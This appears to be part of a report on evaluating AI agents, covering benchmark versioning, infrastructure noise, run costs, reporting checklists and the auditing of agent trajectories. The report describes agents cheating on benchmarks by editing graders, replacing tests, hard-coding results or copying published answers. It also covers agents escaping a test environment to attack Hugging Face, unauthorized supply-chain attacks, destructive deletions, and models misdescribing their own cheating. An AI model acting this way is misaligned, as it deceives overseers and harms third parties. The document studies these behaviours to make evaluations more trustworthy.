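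*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that followed in September. Experts revised the tasks, and engineers repaired the tools and installed every software package that had appeared at least 25 times in 26,302 trajectories. The new version also has a new judge that gives no credit for "scattergunning", in which a model gives several answers so that one might be right. This judge alone lowered some older models' scores by over 20% compared with a simpler one. Claude Fable 5.1's leading score of 68.6% therefore can't be compared with the 24.0% that Vidgen and colleagues reported for the January leader, although both are shares of tasks completed on a first attempt.

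Claude Opus 4.5's score on MCP-Atlas rose from 62.3% to 69.8% after Scale AI changed the evaluation in April 2026. Scale AI upgraded the judge, made the harness retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Under the new rules, Claude leads Kimi K2.5, which scored 64.4%, by 5.4 points, but comparing Claude's old score with Kimi's new one would put Kimi ahead. Scale AI scored every model again, so its own leaderboard doesn't mix old and new scores.

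### When the model changes

One model name can refer to several versions. On version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark, Vals AI lists Qwen 3.8 Max at 50.59% and a version labelled 0902 at 57.87%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.48%, and its 1017 version scored 56.96%. If a paper reports a result only for "Qwen 3.8 Max", readers can't tell which of the two Qwen scores to compare it with, and those scores differ by about 7 points. Mercor's *Model releases* reports a separate result for Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic released it a second time.

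When a provider changes a hosted model without a new label or announcement, outsiders can only infer the change from the model's behavior. An evaluator can ask the same set of single-answer questions every week and check whether the average score shifts by more than chance would explain. Single completions are better for this than agentic episodes because changes in web pages and tools can't affect them.

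The same problem applies to the grading model. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for long web searches, distinguishes between recalculating scores from saved verdicts, which always gives the same result, and running the judge models again, which may not.

Retired models pose another problem. On 8 July 2026, Android Developers' *Changelog* announced that its coding benchmark had moved to new software and listed six models as archived, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B. Anyone can still run GPT OSS 120B on the new software because its weights are public. But once a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can test it under new conditions to update its old scores.

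### Memory, processors and time limits

Agents that write software run their commands in a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much these limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same while the resources ranged from exactly the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the recommended amount.

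With exactly the recommended amount of memory, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, since the system stopped any container that briefly went over the limit. Allowing three times as much cut these errors to 2.1%, but the score didn't rise significantly, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. The rest, more than 2 points, came from agents that could now use methods needing a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data software, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory. Loosening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that write economical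 code to models that use whatever resources are available.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. Financial research agents mostly read documents and do short calculations, so memory probably matters even less for them, but slow responses can still make them exceed a time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its service was busier at some hours, though it hasn't measured this formally. It suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days.

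Anthropic also recommends that each task specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. It advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

Infrastructure problems sometimes keep an evaluator from running a task. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

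## Inspecting trajectories, counting costs and reporting results

A model that gets a single completion right has remembered the answer, worked it out or guessed it. An agent can also succeed by finding the benchmark's answers online, exploiting a weakness in the grader, or reaching the right result by doing something its user would never allow. The final answer can look the same in every case, so the evaluator has to read the trajectory to learn how the agent got there.

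Cheating can greatly raise a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every trajectory. In each task, the agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test software's files.

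An agent can also do damage while working towards an answer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated test of such behavior.

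What counts as cheating can depend on the instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability" at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your ability" as relying on its own thinking, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but a model that still cheated half the time would have only a 3% chance of that result. Clear rules don't always prevent cheating. Kouremetis's strictest prompt reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when he prohibited it.

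### How people and models check trajectories

Evaluators can rarely read every trajectory. At ten minutes each, 20,000 trajectories would take one person more than 3,300 hours. So evaluators usually have a language model screen the trajectories and people check the cases it flags. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported. The AI Security Institute tested its screening model on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the model missed. Both organizations warn that they may have missed some cases.

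Checking only the flagged trajectories removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cases that screening missed. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 trajectories, and the screening model flags 80 of these and 2% of the other 9,900. The reviewers will read 278 trajectories, dismiss 198 and report 80, so the published rate will be 0.8% instead of 1%.

Real estimates differ much more than that. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, whereas his own agents passed by cheating on about 15% of attempts. NIST analysed older data from runs done for other purposes, so differences in the models or their instructions may explain part of the gap.

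Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured how well models locate cheating in 169 trajectories from machine-learning research tasks. The median trajectory has over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. An agent might, for example, edit the grader so that it keeps only the best result instead of the average. The screening model must name the exact commands. Its score combines precision P, the share of the commands it names that really are cheating, with recall R, the share of cheating commands that it names:

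F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that flags the one cheating command and one innocent command has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F₁ of 67%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average F₁ of 64.9%.

This is a stricter test than flagging a suspicious trajectory, because a model that detects the cheating but identifies the wrong command gets no credit. In other ways, the test is easier than real screening. Every trajectory contains cheating, so it doesn't measure false alarms on honest episodes. Li, Jin and colleagues also had a model insert the cheating in 128 of the trajectories. The 41 natural cases came from a search with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test excludes any cases that model missed.

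Another approach is to plant weaknesses in the tasks and have a program monitor whether agents exploit them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of command-line tasks. This detects use of the planted weaknesses without a human or model judge, but it doesn't detect other kinds of cheating.

Finding an attempt to cheat doesn't prove that it changed the score. *BenchShield* (2026) reports cheating in 314 of 456 trajectories, but the ordinary logs almost never showed whether an attempt had affected how the score was calculated. If an agent edits a grading file, the evaluator also needs a record of which copy the grader used.

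Reading an agent's trajectory is more reliable than asking the agent about its behavior. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes the AI Security Institute's tests of five models. When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. In the cases that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected before the July break-in, no agent effectively erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

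### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) to compare models, harnesses and costs in one system. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks it covers had results for four or more of its models in the same harness.

The nine models are Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most benchmarks have their own harness, and three also use a "generalist" harness that Kapoor and colleagues wrote for several kinds of work.

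| Benchmark | Work | Harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using live websites | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| AssistantBench | Research and errands on the web | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | Questions that need search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | CORE-Agent, generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing and plotting scientific data | SAB Self-Debug |
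| SciCode | Programming scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing real software problems | SWE-Agent, generalist |
| USACO | Competitive programming | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
| τ-bench Airline | Helping airline customers | Generalist |

The 21,730 episodes cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Hundreds of virtual machines ran them in parallel, which took hours instead of weeks.

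Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. With higher effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of them. They describe this in the abstract as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect and there were no ties, chance alone would produce at least 21 declines in 36 comparisons about a fifth of the time, so the result is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. The higher setting also allowed the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the finding may not apply to models that reason at greater length.

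Kapoor and colleagues identified the agents on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other agent, or mix of agents, gave better accuracy for the same cost. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. A very cheap model can be on the frontier despite a low score, so Gemini isn't necessarily the best choice for most users. They also published token counts because prices change quickly. The price of o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

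The harness affected both cost and accuracy. On benchmarks with both a specialised and a generalist harness, the specialised one was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the generalist one was cheaper in 20 of 24. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as an effect of the harness, but the two runs also used different models.

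They then had a language model search 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench for certain behaviors. In eight AssistantBench cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers on the web. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. In separate airline tasks, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish such a failure from a harmless refusal to answer.

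The search also found problems in the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had encountered an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that a τ-bench harness included real test questions among its worked examples, so they had to discard the results.

Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since work on easy tasks may also be easier to check. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed a sample of the flagged trajectories by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

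### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

Ordinary benchmarks reveal cheating only when an agent happens to find an opportunity. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, tests for cheating directly. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

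GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Small gaps between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large to be chance.

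These rates don't apply to other benchmarks, which offer different opportunities to cheat. For example, subtracting 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's successes on the Finance Agent Benchmark wouldn't correct its score. Some of the behavior Gray Swan counts wouldn't raise a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The results are a reason to read Gemini's finance trajectories carefully, but they aren't evidence that its answers there were dishonest.

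Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't check whether each scenario's rules are clear. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### What repetition costs

HAL's $40,000 paid for broad coverage but not for precise comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, on 500 tasks, detecting a true gap of 5 points takes 2 runs per agent, a gap of 2 points takes 9, and a gap of 1 point takes 36. Multiplying HAL's cost by those numbers gives $80,000, $360,000 and $1.44 million.

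These totals are probably too low because most of HAL's tests are smaller. It has 12 model settings and 12 pairings of benchmark and harness, which makes an average of about 150 episodes per combination. If that represents one run of 150 tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be about 2.7 points instead of 1.5:

| True gap | Runs needed with 150 tasks | Cost of repeating all of HAL |
|---|---|---|
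| 5 points | 5 | $200,000 |
| 2 points | 30 | $1.2 million |
| 1 point | 118 | $4.7 million |

Large AI developers can afford these sums, but few university groups can. HAL had four funders and free use of OpenAI's models, but its team still did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because doing so would have cost about $20,000. The organisations selling the models are therefore often the ones best able to pay for precise comparisons.

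A narrower question can cost much less to answer. Running two models 30 times each would cost about $780 on ScienceAgentBench, where an evaluation cost $13 on average, and more than $27,000 on Online Mind2Web, where the average was over $450. Running 450 finance questions three times with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $6,500, at $4.83 per question per run. Confirming its 0.91-point lead over Gemini 4 Neon would take roughly 10,000 questions with three runs each, which would cost $145,000 for Fable alone, plus the cost of writing the questions.

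### What to publish with a score

When evaluators can't afford many runs, readers need enough detail to judge how much a score is worth. Each item in this list prevents a particular mistake:

| What to publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | Treating two models with the same name as one |
| Harness code, including prompts | Crediting the model with an improvement in the harness |
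| Tools and their versions | Mistaking a better search engine for a better model |
| Limits on time, turns, tokens and memory | Mistaking an interrupted episode for a lack of ability |
| Dates of the runs | Comparing agents that saw different web pages or needed different answers |
| Number of runs and the rule for combining them | Presenting the luckiest run as typical |
| Uncertainty and how the evaluator calculated it | Ranking models by a gap that chance could explain |
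| Cost per task | Presenting the effect of a bigger budget as a better method |
| Grader, rubric and scoring rule | Comparing strict marks with lenient ones |
| Trajectories | Counting copied answers and harmful shortcuts as successes |

Trajectories are the hardest item to publish because they reveal the questions and often the answers. HAL shared all of its logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. An evaluator with a private test can instead publish trajectories for a few sample questions and let an independent auditor read the rest.

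### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for an earlier stage, the design of the benchmark. The first part covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, the second covers whether the grader recognises success correctly, and the third covers reporting.

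The first two parts can expose faults that the publication list would not reveal. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%. The first agent scored that well because some requests were impossible and the grader checked only that the database hadn't changed. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passed. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, and one agent's score on those 46 tasks was 28 points too low.

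The checklist's 13 reporting items cover open data and code, protection against contamination, the ability the benchmark measures, known flaws and their effects, statistical significance, guidance on interpretation, and baselines for comparison. Both the checklist and the publication list include harness code and uncertainty, but the checklist's reporting items don't specifically require the model version, run dates, cost or trajectories. An evaluator needs both lists, since a fully documented score from a faulty benchmark is still misleading.

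Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA and τ-bench. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and none met every reporting item. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Some newer papers apply the checklist to their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this for Agent4Sci, which has public code and data, figures for variation between runs, and an auditing agent that its developers tested against human judgment. The paper names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. This is a self-assessment, but it gives readers specific claims to check.

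### A finance score checked against the list

Gemini 4 Argon's 65.40% on version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark, from 29 October 2026, is one of the better documented scores in finance. Compared with the publication list, it still has several gaps:

| Item | Published? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly | A name, but no dated label like those on some Qwen and DeepSeek entries |
| Harness code | Yes | Anyone can run it on the public questions |
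| Tools | Partly | The harness has six tools, but nobody can recreate the web search results from those days |
| Limits | Yes | Up to two hours per question, with the remaining settings in the code |
| Dates | Partly | A date for the result, which may differ from the dates of the runs |
| Number of runs | Yes | Three runs of 450 questions |
| Uncertainty | Partly | Covers variation between runs but not the choice of questions |
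| Cost | Yes | An average per question |
| Grader | Partly | The three judges and the scoring rule are public, but most of the rubrics are private |
| Trajectories | Missing | Publishing them would reveal the private test questions |

Vals AI could report the missing uncertainty estimates without rerunning anything, but the unpublished trajectories matter more. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini took its figures from company filings, remembered them or copied somebody else's analysis from the web. An independent auditor could read a random sample of trajectories under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often Gemini did each.
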